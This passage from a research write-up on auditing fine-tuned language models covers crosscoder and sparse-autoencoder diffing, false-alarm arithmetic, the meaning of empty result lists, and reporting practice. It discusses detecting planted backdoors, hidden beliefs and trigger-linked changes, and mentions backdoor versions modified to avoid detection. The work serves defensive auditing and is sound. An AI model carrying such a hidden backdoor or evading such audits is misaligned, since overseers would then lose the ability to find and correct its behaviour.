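Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench. Each was trained on a single model, so the result does not show that joint dictionaries would fail. Finding a relevant latent is only part of an audit, because the agent also has to use what it finds. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that agents sometimes ignored useful tools, were distracted by irrelevant results, or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

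### How many flags are real

A method can find most of the real changes and still give an auditor a list of mostly false alarms. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 100 represent real changes. A method with 80% recall flags 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, it adds 495 false alarms. The auditor then has 575 latents to check, of which about 14% represent real changes.

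As in the synthetic tests, the result depends heavily on how much has changed:

| Real changes | False-positive rate | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | about 100 | 7% |

Narrow fine-tuning is closer to the last two rows, which makes the top-three rule attractive and a second test useful. If steering confirms 90% of the real flags in the first row and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, about 72 real and 50 false flags remain, and the share that are real rises from 14% to 59%. This only works if the second test's errors differ from those of the first. Asking whether a latent sounds related to the suspected behaviour would confirm many of the latents that Claude misjudged in the stage-wise control.

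### What an empty list means

An empty list of private latents could mean that fine-tuning changed nothing important, that shared concepts filled the dictionary, that the cut-off for counting a latent as private was too strict, or that the text never contained the trigger. Changes at other layers may not show up, and a model that uses an old concept in new situations may need no private latent.

The model organisms give some idea of how often the method misses a real change. All ten had changed, but the BatchTopK crosscoders found a working latent in only four. Suppose 50 of 100 models contain a hidden change and the method never raises a false alarm. At the same rate, it would find 20 of the 50 and return an empty list for the other 80 models. Of those 80, 30 would have a hidden change, so an empty list would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that a model has one only from 50% to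 38%.

A method that finds 74% of changes would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on ten models, so even after ten successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be that low. At that rate, the method would miss 13 of the 50 changed models in the same example, and about a fifth of the empty lists would be wrong. This calculation also assumes that the audited models resemble the ten organisms, which is doubtful for models with broader training.

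### What an auditor should report

Jiralerspong and Bricken describe crosscoder diffing as a first step for discovery, which rigorous validation has to follow. A report should therefore give readers enough information to judge both steps:

- **The text and layer.** The report should say which text both models processed, at which layer, and whether it included fine-tuning data or suspected triggers. Kocher and colleagues found one hidden belief about colour words only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text can decide what an audit finds.
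- **The dictionary and the labelling rule.** This includes its size, its sparsity rule, any reserved blocks, and the formula and cut-off for private latents. Delta-Crosscoder's most useful latents would have counted as shared under the usual cut-offs. Even with an empty private list, the auditor should inspect the most extreme latents and report their scores.
- **All the flags.** The auditor should give the number of latents flagged, checked and confirmed, along with the test that confirmed them. A few convincing examples do not tell readers whether the list was 90% right or 14% right.
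- **A harmless control.** Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a control for each of their five backdoors on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be. In one of them, the trigger ranked just as high in the control, so the method had found what the model learned to read and not a backdoor.
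- **A known change of realistic size.** The auditor can plant a behaviour in a copy of the original model, mix in ordinary data, and run the whole audit on it. Repeating this with weaker changes shows roughly where detection starts to fail.
- **Other methods on the same models.** Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and outputs, and each method failed on some backdoor or on a version modified to avoid it. Kocher and colleagues recommend logit comparison as one of the first steps in any audit. If it finds a change that the crosscoder missed, the report should say so.

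Private labels also need the checks described earlier for shrinkage and decoupling, and findings should recur with other random seeds. If the audit finds nothing, the report should state which planted changes the same procedure did find, how the auditor planted them, and how much ordinary data was mixed in. For example, a report of no private latents is much more informative if it adds that the same procedure detected a planted false fact in eight of ten copies trained on equal amounts of ordinary text.
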